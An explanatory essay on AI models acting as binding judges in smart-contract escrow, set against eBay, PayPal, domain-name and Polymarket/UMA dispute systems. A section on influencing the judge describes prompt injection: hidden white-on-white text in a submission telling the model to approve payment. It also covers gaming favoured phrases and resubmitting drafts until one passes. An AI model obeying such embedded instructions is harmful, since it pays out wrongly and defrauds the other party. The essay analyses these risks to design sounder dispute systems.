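# Language Models as Binding Adjudicators in Automated Contracts and Marketplaces

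## What changes when an AI verdict moves money

Some contracts and online marketplaces now let a large language model, the kind of AI program behind ChatGPT, decide whether one party kept its side of a deal. Software then pays out according to the model's answer. Many of these arrangements run on smart contracts, which are programs that hold money and pay it out when coded conditions are met. They usually run on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. *The Governance of Blockchain Dispute Resolution* (Allen, Lane and Poblet, 2020) describes the simple case, in which the program releases a payment from escrow when a date passes or an event happens. Escrow is money locked with a third party or a program until someone rules on who receives it.

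A smart contract, which is a program on a blockchain, can check a date but cannot look up whether a plane landed late. Collins's *Oracles*, a page of the Ethereum blockchain's documentation, explains that thousands of computers run the same contract and must all reach the same result. If each computer fetched an exchange rate for itself, they would get different numbers and could no longer agree on the ledger. An oracle solves this by writing one answer about the outside world onto the blockchain for every computer to use. In the flight insurance example in the American Arbitration Association's *Smart Contracts* (2026), a data provider reports the delay and the contract pays the passenger.

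A data feed can report whether a flight was two hours late, but not whether a piece of commissioned work is good enough. Allen and colleagues connect this to the old point in economics that contracts are always incomplete, because the parties cannot foresee every eventuality and writing down even the foreseeable ones takes time and money. Code makes the problem worse because its rules must be written in advance. Courts and arbitrators have traditionally filled the gaps. A language model can also fill them, though imperfectly, since it can read a brief and a finished piece of work in ordinary prose and answer yes or no. A model used this way is an AI judge, which decides a claim from rules and evidence.

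### A report for 10,000 dollars

Suppose a buyer commissions a market study for 10,000 dollars. The brief requires forty pages, at least twenty interviews with people in the trade, and recommendations based on data. The buyer locks the money in a smart contract, and the seller uploads the study. A model then evaluates whether the study meets the brief. The contract pays the seller if the model's verdict is yes and refunds the buyer otherwise.

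*How to Build a Payments App with Instant, Low-Cost Payouts* (2025), from the payments company Circle, presents a sample application with almost exactly this design. Its contract has one function for depositing the money, one for releasing it to the seller and one for returning it to the buyer. Only one account, labeled the agent in the code, can release or return the money. The AI first extracts the deliverables, deadlines and payment terms from the written agreement. When the work arrives, the AI checks it against that agreement, and if every condition is met, the application signs the release from the agent's account. The documentation for Arc, Circle's blockchain, sets out the same arrangement in six steps, with an OpenAI vision model as the evaluator, meaning the person, program or model that decides whether delivered work earns payment. Both are demonstrations for developers, not live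 markets, but they show that handing the decision to an AI takes little code.

The same model could instead send the buyer a score for the same study, such as 72 out of 100, with a note that it probably meets the brief. The buyer could then read the study, notice that half the interviewees do not exist, and refuse to pay. This score is advisory, so a mistake in it costs nothing unless a person acts on it. A binding verdict moves money without any further human decision, so a mistake in it immediately costs somebody up to 10,000 dollars.

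### The price of a wrong ruling

Suppose the study is bad, the buyer deserves a refund, and the judge's error rate for studies like this one, the share of cases in which it rules for the wrong side, is 10%. With 10,000 dollars at stake, the seller can expect to gain 1,000 dollars on average from the judge's honest mistakes. If some manipulation raises the chance of a wrong ruling to 30%, the expected gain rises to 3,000 dollars. The manipulation is therefore worth 2,000 dollars to the seller, minus the cost of carrying it out and any penalty for getting caught.

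Add a human reviewer who looks at every ruling before payment and catches 80% of the wrong ones. Without manipulation, 2% of bad studies now get paid; with it, 6%. The difference is worth 400 dollars. In general the gain is

*gain = amount at stake × rise in the error rate × share of wrong rulings that survive review*

which here is 10,000 × 0.20 × 0.20. The calculation assumes that the reviewer catches manipulated errors as often as innocent ones, and this may be too kind. A reviewer will probably spot a strange instruction buried in the text, but well-forged interview transcripts could fool a person as easily as a model. If only half of the errors that manipulation adds come to light, the gain goes back up to 1,000 dollars.

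The buyer has the opposite temptation, because a buyer who gets the judge to reject a good study keeps both the study and the money.

There is also reason to doubt that the 10% would stay the same once money depended on the verdict. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models people who differ in how they would behave if nobody were judging them and in how easily they can make themselves look better. As the stakes rise, an observer learns more about their skill at gaming and less about their natural behaviour. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) finds that the more strongly a decision-maker relies on data, the more people manipulate it and the less informative it becomes. Both results are theoretical, and neither was derived from AI judges. The second paper also treats manipulation as pure gaming with no useful by-product, whereas a seller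 who conducts five more interviews to get a favourable verdict has improved the study. Still, an error rate from a trial run with nothing at stake may be a poor guide to the error rate once 10,000 dollars depends on each answer.

### Rules, evidence, judge, appeal

A party that wants a particular ruling can try to influence the wording of the rules, the evidence, the judge (including who chooses it) or the appeal.

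The parties work on the rules before anyone delivers anything. A seller who gets "interviews with people in the trade" cut down to "interviews" can meet the requirement with twenty short calls to friends. The rules also include the method of counting, which is easier to overlook. *RFC: Procedure Manifests* (2026), a proposal on a forum for Ethereum developers, would have both parties agree in advance on the full procedure: the scoring rubric, the exact model and prompts, the admissible evidence, who wins when the answer is unclear, and how the money then moves. Its worked example ran three AI judges five times each. If confidence in a result fell below 0.7, the buyer won by default. But the draft didn't specify how to combine five confidence figures into one. A commenter constructed a case in which one judge's five figures had an average of 0.81 and a median of 0.69. With the same evidence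 and votes, the contract paid the seller if it used the average and refunded the buyer if it used the median. The proposal's next version removed confidence from the ruling.

Evidence tampering means changing or fabricating what the judge reads instead of influencing the judge. The invented interviews in the market study would be an example. A model that sees only what the seller uploads, as in Arc's design, cannot independently check whether an interviewee exists. Evidence can cause disputes even when nobody fakes it. On Polymarket, a site where people bet on real-world events, disputes arise more from uncertain and changing evidence than from the wording of the rules, according to *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration* (2026).

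The crudest way to influence the judge is prompt injection, which means placing text in submitted material that the model treats as an instruction. A seller could write, in white letters on a white page, that the study meets every requirement and that the model should approve payment. A subtler method is to find out which headings and phrases the model tends to reward. A party could also influence who picks the model, which Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* treats as the successor to the old fight over who arbitrates. In Circle's sample, the smart contract recognises only the agent's account, so whoever controls that account could swap or skip the model and the contract would still pay. Naming an exact model in the agreement helps only for a while, because AI companies retire old versions. A commenter on the *RFC* warned that a model might be retired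 within months, while the contract is still in force, and that it might be replaced without notice or not replaced at all.

A first ruling stands unless someone challenges it. The dispute layer is the appeal procedure that can overturn the ruling before payment is final. Circle describes no such procedure for its sample. Where one exists, a party can profit from making a challenge slow or expensive, or from influencing whoever hears it. Wealthier parties also have an advantage. Some systems require a bond, which is money that a party posts with a claim or challenge and loses if the ruling goes against it. Others settle disputes by a token-weighted vote, in which each holder's influence is proportional to the tokens it commits.

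### Irreversible payments and shared judges

A customer who pays by card can often get a mistaken payment reversed, but confirmed blockchain transactions are generally hard to undo. The American Arbitration Association warns that a loss from faulty data or a coding error may be impossible to reverse. Once a payment reaches finality, the system itself will not reverse it. A court might still order the seller to return the money, but the buyer would first have to know who the seller is and where to find them.

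The contract may narrow that route too. Parties can adopt the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Digital Dispute Resolution Rules* (2021) by adding one sentence to their agreement. The rules make the outcome of an "automatic dispute resolution process" legally binding, and their definition of that process expressly covers an artificial intelligence agent whose decision takes effect directly in the digital system. The accompanying guidance leaves room for a human arbitrator to decide whether the automatic process worked as intended, which is a different complaint from saying that the study was bad and the model got it wrong.

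The risk also grows because many contracts can use the same model. Suppose it costs a dishonest seller 5,000 dollars in time and testing to find a trick that works, and each contract is worth 2,000 dollars to the cheat. The trick loses money on one contract but is profitable on three, and every further contract is nearly pure profit until somebody notices. With the 80% reviewer in place, the seller would need thirteen contracts to make a profit. Human arbitrators can be fooled too, but a trick that works on one may not work on the next, and people grow suspicious. A fixed model remains just as easy to fool after each case, and anyone with access to it can practise in private.

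The *RFC* counts it as an advantage that both sides could run the judge cheaply before any dispute, so that a seller learns about a missing section in time to write it. The same access lets another seller try two hundred drafts of a bad study and upload the one that passes, and a little randomness in the model helps that seller. One participant in the thread had used a model as the acceptance test on a delivery contract, with its randomness setting at zero, and found that about 4% of verdicts changed when the test ran again. This is one person's experience, but the changes fell on borderline, half-finished work, which is the work people argue about. Among cases that reach a dispute, the share of unstable verdicts would therefore be well above 4%.

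A second judge helps less if it is the same model as the first. HackQuest's *Docket Arbiter*, an escrow project that has run only on a test network, therefore uses models from two different companies. It describes a submission in which one model caught a miscounted syllable that the other missed.

### Claims too small for a court

Despite these drawbacks, people might agree to an AI judge mostly because going to court is slow and expensive. In England and Wales, according to *Civil court fees (EX50)*, a claimant seeking £10,000 pays £455 to start the case and £346 for a small-claims hearing, about 8% of the sum. For a £500 claim, the two fees come to £109, or 22%. A winner can usually recover the fees but not the time. The Law Gazette reported that small claims took 41 weeks to reach trial in April to June 2026. The county court received a record 571,250 new claims in the same quarter, according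 to Legal Futures' *Record number of claims lodged at the county court* (2026). A claimant's prospects are worse if the seller lives abroad.

A model can compare a study with a brief in minutes and for very little money. In a dispute over a few hundred pounds, the realistic alternative to an AI judge with a 10% error rate is often no judge at all, and a seller who knows that nobody will sue has little reason to do the work properly. Kessler, writing in the *New Law Journal*, thinks some litigants might accept the risk of an inaccurate decision in return for speed and low cost. Kessler also thinks that English law would probably not recognise an AI's decision as an arbitration award, but that parties could still agree by contract to let an AI determine their dispute. Whether the decision counts as an award matters less when the money is held in escrow, because the winner does not have to chase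 the loser for payment.

Small sums also seem to discourage cheating, but less so when many contracts use the same judge. On one 500-dollar contract, the manipulation that was worth 2,000 dollars is worth at most 100, and few people would go to much trouble for that. Across a thousand such contracts, it is worth up to 100,000 dollars to whoever finds it, and no single victim loses enough to investigate.

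## eBay claims and domain-name rulings: private decisions that enforce themselves

Private companies were deciding millions of small claims, and moving money based on the results, long before language models could judge disputes. In 1999 the online marketplace eBay began offering dispute resolution through a link to a university mediation project. The project received about 200 disputes in two weeks, more than anyone had handled online before, as its founder, Ethan Katsh, recalls in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *The Evolution of ODR*. *Using Technology to Manage High Volume Caseloads* (Rule, 2010) reports that by 2010 eBay and its payment subsidiary PayPal were handling over 60 million disputes a year, and that software alone resolved 90% of them. Trademark owners also got a private procedure in 1999, for disputes over internet domain names. In both systems the winner doesn't have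 to go to court to enforce the ruling.

### From a web form to a refund

Colin Rule, who became eBay's first full-time employee for dispute resolution in 2003, describes a three-step process in *Designing a Global Online Dispute Resolution System* (2017): diagnosis, negotiation and decision. A buyer first picks the problem from a series of forms, usually that the item never arrived or that it didn't match the listing. Software then writes the opening message to the seller. Buyers get no free text box at this point because angry first messages tended to ruin the conversation. Sellers do get one, since they already have the money and want to avoid a bad review.

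If the two sides can't agree, either can ask eBay to decide the case. Rule's team wanted every case to end in a ruling because a seller who has been paid for a broken laptop gains by stalling. According to *eBay's De Facto Low Value High Volume Resolution Process* (Del Duca, Rule and Rimpfel, 2014), buyers at that time had 30 days from delivery to contact the seller, the two sides had three business days to negotiate, and eBay answered within 48 hours of escalation. eBay's guide for Australian sellers, *Manage returns, missing items and refunds for sellers*, sets the same three-day limit and lets sellers appeal for up to 30 days after the case closes if they have new evidence, such as photographs of an undamaged item.

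Some of these decisions involve very little judgment. In ChannelX's *Computers rule on some eBay UK disputes* (2015), eBay confirmed that algorithms settle certain cases with specific criteria. Claims about missing parcels are well suited to this. The seller wins if a carrier connected to eBay's systems recorded a delivery on time, and otherwise the buyer gets a refund. Neither party writes that record, so it is harder to fake than a market study that a seller uploads to an AI judge. But the record shows only that a parcel arrived, so if the buyer says it contained the wrong item, somebody still has to decide whom to believe.

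The 90% figure can mislead because a large share of eBay's disputes were about unpaid items, where the winning bidder never paid and the seller wanted eBay's commission back. The commission was usually no more than 1 or 2% of the price, or a dollar or two on a typical sale. Software ran the whole process, for tens of millions of cases a year according to Del Duca and colleagues. The seller could give the bidder a "strike", and the bidder could appeal. Rule writes that the system granted every first appeal automatically, which bidders didn't know, and that 98% of appeals were first appeals. Staff read only the rest. The software's mistakes did little harm, because little money was at stake and a bidder could reverse the first one just by appealing. Its record in these cases is almost no evidence of how well a program would judge whether a handbag is genuine.

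### The platform already has the money

Under PayPal's Purchase Protection terms (2026), opening a dispute freezes all the money from that sale in the seller's account. The buyer then has 20 days to turn the dispute into a claim before it lapses. PayPal can ask for receipts, outside evaluations or police reports, and it decides "in its sole discretion". The loser may be able to appeal with new evidence or by pointing to an error. The freeze creates a kind of escrow after the sale, so a ruling for the buyer takes effect as soon as PayPal releases the money. eBay warns its Canadian sellers that if they ignore a case, they can lose by default and must then reimburse the company.

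The company holding the money also judges the dispute, and it has its own commercial interests. eBay sets the fees, chooses which listings to promote and suspends accounts, and users rarely saw it as impartial. Rule had expected them to see it as neutral because it neither buys nor sells.

A British case from 2026 shows how final such a ruling can be. A seller, Miss C, was told that she had a strong case, but eBay ruled for the buyer, who got a refund and kept the item. Miss C was told that she could appeal, and later that she couldn't. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6195491*, the ombudsman agreed that she had ended up with neither the item nor the money, but could not review the ruling because the marketplace company that made it is outside the ombudsman's powers. eBay's regulated payments company had only placed a hold on her balance. In *DRN-5849186*, another seller in a similar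 position was told that she might have a claim against the marketplace and could look for free legal advice. Sellers can in principle go to court, but few people will sue over a sale worth 100 dollars.

Users looked for weaknesses in every new process as soon as it launched. Some sellers completed a sale, kept the profit, and told eBay that the buyer had cancelled, so that eBay would refund its commission. eBay stopped this by asking the buyer to confirm the cancellation. This check is easy to run and fairly effective, because the evidence comes from the person with the least reason to help the seller cheat. It would fail against a seller who also controls the buyer's account.

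### Chargebacks and false claims

A buyer who paid by card can also ask the bank that issued the card to reverse the payment, which is called a chargeback. Under eBay's *Payment Dispute Seller Protections*, eBay may hold the disputed money for up to 30 days while the bank decides. If the bank sides with the buyer and eBay's protections for sellers don't apply, eBay recovers the refund from the seller.

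PayPal's terms let a buyer who loses a PayPal claim try again with the card issuer, whose rules may be broader and may cover goods that are merely unsatisfactory. A buyer who starts with the card issuer can't go to PayPal afterwards. A buyer who starts with PayPal can therefore have the dispute decided twice, by different companies, and the seller has to win both times.

Reversible payments protect buyers from dishonest sellers, but they also invite false claims. Someone who has received a 100-dollar jacket can report that it never came, and if the lie has a 30% chance of working, it is worth 30 dollars on average for a few minutes of typing. A buyer could also try to collect twice, first from the seller and then from the bank. eBay closes its own case as soon as a buyer files a chargeback, and a seller who has already paid a refund can appeal with proof of the lost chargeback. The main deterrent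 for dishonest buyers is the risk of losing an account or a card.

### Three proofs and a ten-day wait

Anyone can register an unused domain name, such as example.com, for a few dollars. In the 1990s speculators registered the names of well-known companies and offered to sell them to those companies, a practice called cybersquatting. In 1999 ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the domain-name system, adopted the Uniform Domain-Name Dispute-Resolution Policy (UDRP). ICANN accredits registrars, the companies that sell domain names, for addresses like .com only if they adopt the policy. Customers accept the policy as part of the contract when they buy a name.

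ICANN's *Draft Updates to Implement EPDP Curative Rights Recommendations* (2026) reproduces the policy with proposed changes. A complainant has to prove three things:

1. The domain name is identical or confusingly similar to a trademark in which the complainant has rights.
2. The holder has no rights or legitimate interests in the name.
3. The holder registered the name in bad faith and is using it in bad faith.

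Offering to sell the domain name to the trademark owner for more than it cost can be evidence of bad faith. Running a genuine business under that name, or making fair non-commercial use of it, such as for criticism, counts in the holder's favour.

The complainant files with one of the five dispute providers that ICANN currently approves. ICANN's *Rules for Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy* (2013) then require the registrar to lock the name so that the holder can't transfer it. The holder has 20 days to respond. By default the provider appoints a single panelist from its own list, and the complainant pays. Either side can ask for three panelists instead. Each side then proposes three candidates, and the provider tries to appoint one from each list. It picks the third from five other candidates after hearing both sides' preferences. A holder who asks for the larger panel pays half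 the fee.

The panel can only cancel the registration or transfer it to the complainant, so it can't award damages. If the complainant wins, the registrar waits ten business days and then carries out the ruling, unless the holder shows within that time that they have sued the complainant. It then waits until the parties settle or the lawsuit ends. Every complainant must accept in advance the jurisdiction of a court where either the registrar or the holder is based, so the holder has a court in which to sue.

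This is an early design for delayed finality. A challenge during the ten days prevents the transfer, so nobody has to recover the name afterward. A smart contract can copy most of this by holding the money for ten days after a verdict and paying out only if nobody has challenged the verdict.

According to NIPC Law's *Introduction to Domain Name Dispute Resolution* (2015), very few decisions are challenged. This could be because the panels are usually right or because suing costs too much. Adjibi, Avgetidis and colleagues found in *Repairing Trust in Domain Name Disputes Practices* (2026) that legal fees of around 100,000 dollars are common when these disputes reach American federal courts. A holder who has an even chance of winning and can't recover the fees would need a name worth more than 200,000 dollars to make the lawsuit worthwhile. Most names are worth less than that, so the ten days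 to sue offer their holders little protection.

Waiting also has a drawback for the winner. Adjibi and colleagues estimated transfer dates by watching when a disputed name moved to different servers, and found a median of 24 business days after the decision. About 1% of names appeared to move before the ten days were up. Security scanners had flagged 5,678 of the names as malicious before the ruling, and registrars took longer than usual to transfer nearly half of these, up to four months. The lock doesn't take a website offline, so a fake shop could keep cheating customers during that time. Money held in escrow does no such harm, so a pause is easier to justify for a payment than for a domain name.

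### Do complainants choose friendly judges?

The complainant chooses the provider and usually pays the whole fee, so a provider that rules for trademark owners more often could expect more business. Choosing a court or provider because it seems likely to rule in one's favour is called forum shopping. In *Rough Justice*, Mueller (2000) tested for it using the first 621 decisions, which came from three providers: the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency; the National Arbitration Forum (NAF) in the United States; and eResolution in Canada.

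| Provider | Share of cases filed | Complainants who lost | Average time to decide | Fee for one name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WIPO | 61% | 18% | 45 days | 1,000 dollars |
| NAF | 31% | 19% | 37 days | 750 dollars |
| eResolution | 7% | 49% | 55 days | 750 dollars |

eResolution was as cheap as any of them and got the fewest cases. In Mueller's regression, its record of ruling against complainants was the strongest predictor of whether a case went there, ahead of its slowness. The complainant's home country mattered more in the choice between WIPO and NAF, whose loss rates were almost the same. Mueller concluded that forum shopping existed to some degree. By early 2002 eResolution was bankrupt, according to an update of a later study that Politech (2002), a mailing list, carried.

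The evidence is suggestive but thin, because it depends on one unusual provider with 49 decisions and Mueller couldn't measure whether that provider received weaker complaints. Unanswered complaints, which complainants nearly always win, don't seem to explain the difference. In a smaller set of cases where the holder responded, holders won 39% at eResolution, 26% at NAF and 22% at WIPO, though the eResolution figure comes from only 28 cases.

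The outcome also depends on the individual panelist. Mueller describes an angry customer of the car dealer Quirk who registered eight names, including quirkautos.com, for a website criticising the business. Quirk filed three complaints with NAF, and each went to a different panelist. Two transferred the names, and the third ruled that the criticism was protected speech. The choice of model could matter in the same way when the judge is an AI.

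Across 3,094 decisions, Geist (2001) found in *ICANN UDRP Raises Panelist Allocation Bias Concerns* that complainants won 83% of cases decided by a single panelist, whom the provider chooses, and 60% of those decided by three, where the parties have a say in the selection. Geist also argued that providers steered cases towards panelists who favoured complainants. Geist (2010), in *Study on NAF Domain Name Dispute Resolution Finds Disproportionate Panelist Allocation*, reports that an update by Zak Muscovitch found one panelist had handled nearly 10% of almost 10,000 NAF cases. That distribution is odd, but it doesn't prove that the panelist ruled wrongly.

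A good explanation for the gap between 83% and 60% is that the two kinds of panel hear different cases. A holder with a real defence pays for a bigger panel, while a cybersquatter with no defence usually doesn't bother. Adjibi and colleagues, who analysed 90,153 decisions in English up to August 2024, think their data support this explanation. When the holder responded, complainants still won over 70% of cases before one panelist at four of the five providers, but generally less than half before three. Part of that gap could still be due to how providers appoint single panelists, and we can't separate the two causes from these figures.

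High win rates for complainants are also weak evidence of bias, because a fair panel will side with most complainants if most complaints concern obvious cybersquatting. *The UDRP Process 2026* (2026), from the domain-name company Com Laude, maintains that the policy works well for the bad-faith registrations it was meant for, and credits this point to Brian Beckham, who heads WIPO's domain dispute section. Donahey and colleagues rejected the forum-shopping charge early on, and recent studies comparing providers' market shares with complainants' win rates were inconclusive.

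Adjibi and colleagues instead tracked the law firms that file the complaints. They found 291 firms that kept alternating between providers. Of these, 169 were more likely to choose a provider where they had recently won more often. Another 62 firms switched providers permanently right after a loss. Together these firms filed 26,977 disputes, or 34% of those in which the complainant had a lawyer.

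That third is better read as an upper limit, because it includes every dispute these firms filed, even those where past results didn't affect the choice of provider. The average correlation was a modest 0.35, and a firm might both win more and file more at a provider whose procedures it knows well. The study also didn't examine whether any decision was correct. It is fairly strong evidence that many lawyers pay attention to where they win, but much weaker evidence that providers skew their rulings to attract them.

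eBay took the risk seriously enough to design around it. In 2005 it copied the UDRP for disputes over reviews of car sellers, some of whom complained that buyers threatened them with bad reviews to extract extra concessions. But eBay assigned the cases to three outside providers in rotation. Rule expected this to end forum shopping and to keep the providers honest, because none would want results far out of line with the other two. The first expectation seems sound. The second is less convincing, since three providers can agree with each other and all be wrong.

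Mueller opposed assigning cases to providers at random because a slow or expensive provider would still get its share, and proposed that registrars choose the provider instead. Another option is to have three panelists decide every case. Adjibi and colleagues found that this adds only about a week, but someone would have to pay the panelists.

### What an anonymous contract has to replace

eBay knows each user's history and can close an account. A registrar has to confirm who holds a disputed name, and a complainant has to name a court where the holder can sue. A smart contract between two anonymous parties may have none of this. Arnone and Giacalone (2026), in *Designing Inclusive Crypto-Asset Dispute Resolution*, point out that such disputes often involve pseudonymous parties, irreversible transactions and no clear jurisdiction, and that there may be no identifiable company in the middle.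 Allen and colleagues cite two legal scholars, Kaal and Calcaterra, who think these features put crypto disputes beyond the reach of existing legal systems altogether. That goes too far for a contract between two named companies, but it is a fair description of a deal between strangers who know only each other's wallet addresses.

The UDRP has courts behind it but hardly any penalties. Adjibi and colleagues identified 446 domain holders who had each faced at least ten disputes, and 279 of them had lost every time. A cybersquatter who loses a name can register another for a few dollars. Trademark owners who abuse the process don't risk much either. Panels have found 596 times that a complainant was trying to take a name in bad faith, but the policy doesn't let the holder recover any money.

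An eBay seller with ten years of good reviews has a lot to lose by cheating on a 100-dollar sale, but someone using an anonymous wallet created this morning has nothing to lose unless the contract took a bond first. For small claims, it is hard to set a bond that is large enough to deter a cheat but small enough for an honest buyer to post. eBay had a similar problem when it considered filing fees, because hardly anyone will pay 30 dollars to resolve a 50-dollar dispute. A bond is easier to accept, since the winner gets it back, but the buyer still has to have the money and trust the judge enough to risk it.

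## Polymarket and UMA: disputes decided by token holders

The betting site Polymarket takes bonds from people who may be identified only by their wallet addresses. When they disagree about who won a bet, holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA, most of whom are also anonymous, vote to decide the outcome. No AI takes part in these votes, but some developers want a language model to give the first ruling in a dispute and token holders like these to decide appeals.

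### One dollar or nothing

A trader who buys 100 "Yes" shares at 30 cents each pays 30 dollars. If the answer is yes, each share pays one dollar and the trader makes a profit of 70 dollars. If the answer is no, the shares are worthless and the money goes to the people who bought "No" at 70 cents. Traders often treat the price as a probability, here 30%. A smart contract holds the money and relies on an oracle to determine which shares pay.

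This all-or-nothing payout makes a wrong ruling most valuable when the right answer is most obvious. If almost everybody expects "No", a "Yes" share might cost 3 cents. Someone who finds enough sellers at that price can buy 100,000 shares for 3,000 dollars and collect 100,000 dollars if the oracle wrongly rules "Yes".

### From a 750-dollar bond to a vote

UMA, short for Universal Market Access, is a separate project from Polymarket. Its procedure, as Polymarket's documentation describes it, lets uncontroversial answers through quickly and saves the vote for the rest:

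1. Someone proposes an outcome and posts a bond, typically 750 dollars.
2. For two hours, anyone can challenge the proposal by posting a bond of the same size. If nobody does, this first ruling is final and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward.
3. A first challenge starts a second round with a new proposal.
4. If someone challenges the second proposal too, people debate the evidence on the chat service Discord for 24 to 48 hours. UMA holders then vote for about 48 hours.

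A disputed market takes four to six days in all. The vote counts tokens, not people. Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles*, from a company that is developing an AI oracle of its own, gives the rule as a fraction:

*share for overturning = tokens that vote to overturn ÷ all tokens that vote*

The proposed outcome is rejected if this share reaches 50%. One holder with 150,000 tokens therefore outvotes a hundred people with 1,000 each. Devor (2026) explains in *Polymarket’s Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes* that the winning side receives part of the tokens that voters on the losing side committed.

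The bond makes careless proposals expensive. The reward for a correct proposal is 2 dollars, according to PolymarketGuide's *UMA Oracle*, an independent guide. If challengers catch every mistake, a proposer has to be right about 99.7% of the time to break even. Challengers can be wrong more often and still break even. Under an earlier version of Polymarket's documentation, the winner of a dispute received half of the loser's bond, so a challenger would risk 750 dollars to gain 375 and would need to be right two-thirds of the time.

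The incentives are different for somebody who has also bet on the outcome. A trader who stands to gain 50,000 dollars from a false answer profits on average from proposing it if there is at least a 1.5% chance that nobody will object within two hours. A trader with 50 dollars in the same market has little reason to put up 750 dollars to dispute that answer, and must rely on somebody with more at stake to do so.

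### A quarter of the tokens

In early 2025, a Polymarket contract let users bet on whether Ukraine would sign a rare-earth minerals deal with the United States before April. According to Gensyn, there was no evidence that a deal existed, but a single holder with more than 25% of UMA's tokens forced a "Yes". About $7 million in bets settled on that answer.

A holder with a quarter of all tokens can win a vote alone if fewer than half of all tokens take part, because only the tokens voted are counted. Even if every token takes part, the holder needs only about a third of the other tokens to be voted the same way. Some of the other voters have a reason to go along, because those in the minority are penalized even if they voted for the truth. An honest voter who sees a large holder backing "Yes" can expect to lose tokens by voting against it.

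Voting power costs money, and large holders of UMA would hurt themselves by making its rulings worthless. How well this deters an attack depends on the token's price. Devor reports that in May 2026 UMA traded at 51 cents, down 98% from its peak, and that all the tokens together were worth roughly $46 million. At that price, a quarter of them would cost about $11.5 million and half about $23 million, although buying that many would drive the price up. The buyer would also still own the tokens after the vote. Single Polymarket contracts have attracted more than $100 million in trading. A ruling moves less money than that, because trading volume counts the same share each time it changes hands, but the margin of safety still looks thin.

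Gensyn has an interest in describing the minerals vote this way, since it proposes to have an AI make the first ruling and to require more than a simple majority to overturn it. But the arithmetic doesn't depend on that description.

### What counts as a suit

The most famous UMA dispute was about whether an outfit counted as a suit. Polymarket asked whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, who usually dresses casually, would wear a suit between 22 May and 30 June 2025. On 25 June he appeared in an outfit that the BBC and the New York Post called a suit, according to *‘This Isn’t Decentralized,’ Says Polymarket Power User as Zelenskyy’s Suit Controversy Unfolds*. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration*, which mainly tests whether language models reach the same verdicts as UMA's voters, describes the outfit as a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, worn at a NATO summit. People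 who bet "No" objected that a suit normally has matching pieces or a tie.

The market first showed "Yes". According to Particle News, UMA's oracle overturned this on 1 July, and the final answer on 8 July was "No". Traders had wagered more than $237 million.

Everyone had seen the same photographs, so better evidence would not have settled the dispute. According to Gensyn, one argument for "No" was that, under an earlier ruling, a similar outfit was not a suit. That argument is reasonable up to a point, because traders who knew about the ruling may have relied on it when they bought shares. But someone who had read only the question would presumably have understood "suit" as the newspapers used it.

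UMA's penalties also give an old ruling more weight than it may deserve. Suppose a voter is sure that the outfit is a suit but thinks there is a 70% chance that most tokens will go to "No". Voting honestly then has a 70% chance of costing the voter money. It is safer to vote the way others probably will, and a precedent helps voters make the same guess about that. DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market* similarly criticizes the system for rewarding, in practice, people who follow the largest voting bloc.

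Angry traders blamed the concentration of votes in a few hands. Hart Lambur, one of UMA's founders, rejected the claims of manipulation but promised to look at reforms. It is hard to tell from the result whether the vote was manipulated, because both answers were defensible. An AI judge would have no tokens at stake, but someone would still have to specify which meaning of "suit" it should use.

### A "permanent" peace

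The same problem came back in June 2026, in several contracts with different deadlines on whether the United States and Iran would sign a peace deal. By then people had traded more than 345 million dollars on them, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Polymarket Traders Clash Over $345 Million Iran Peace Market* (2026). The contract that expired on 15 June was on a "permanent peace deal" and accounted for more than 120 million dollars of that total.

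According to The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026), the rules required a qualifying agreement to state explicitly that hostilities had ended or would permanently cease, or to clearly signal a "lasting end to hostilities". Just before the deadline, the two governments announced an agreement that *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) calls an interim deal to reopen the Strait of Hormuz.

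Both sides had good arguments. The strait was to reopen for only 60 days, and temporary ceasefires didn't count. But 杨 reports in *Polymarket伊朗和平合约陷争议* that Pakistan's prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, had described the agreement as an immediate and permanent end to military operations. Traders also disagreed about whether an announcement was enough. One who lost about $2,300 told CTech that the agreement had to be in writing and that nobody had published a signed document by the deadline.

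On 17 June, during the vote, President Trump called the agreement a memorandum of understanding and said he would go back to bombing if he didn't like it. Voters had to decide whether a remark made after the deadline could show what the agreement had meant before the deadline.

More than 99% of the voting power backed "Yes", and the market paid out on that result. Because voters lose tokens for being in the minority, the near-unanimous vote may only mean that they could tell which side would win. It might also mean that the question was easy. Traders who lose money complain about correct rulings too, so their complaints alone don't show that this one was wrong.

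A clearer rule, such as one requiring a signed, published text by 15 June, would have been simple for a person or a model to apply. But it could also have produced a "No" if the fighting had ended for good and the text came two days late. Whoever writes the question has to choose between a test that is easy to check and one that matches what people meant to bet on.

### Clarifications after the fact

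Ynet's *Bettors threaten lawsuit over Polymarket’s Iran deal ruling* reports that some losing bettors threatened to sue over the Iran ruling. In another market, two traders, William Wood and Thomas Bush, did sue Polymarket. They had bet that Strategy, a company that holds bitcoin, would sell some of it by 31 May 2026. According to The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026), Strategy disclosed in a regulatory filing after the deadline that it had sold 32 bitcoins between 26 and 31 May. Polymarket issued a clarification on 1 June that, the plaintiffs say, required public confirmation of a sale by 31 May. The market closed as "No" on 3 June with 98.6% of the voting power behind that outcome, according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026).

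Polymarket's documentation allows clarifications in rare cases, provided they don't change the fundamental intent of the question. A question about whether a company will sell bitcoin by a certain date seems to be about when the sale happens, not when it becomes public. The best argument for requiring the sale to be public by that date is that a market can't stay open for weeks in case a filing reveals one. Even so, traders should have been able to read that requirement before they bet.

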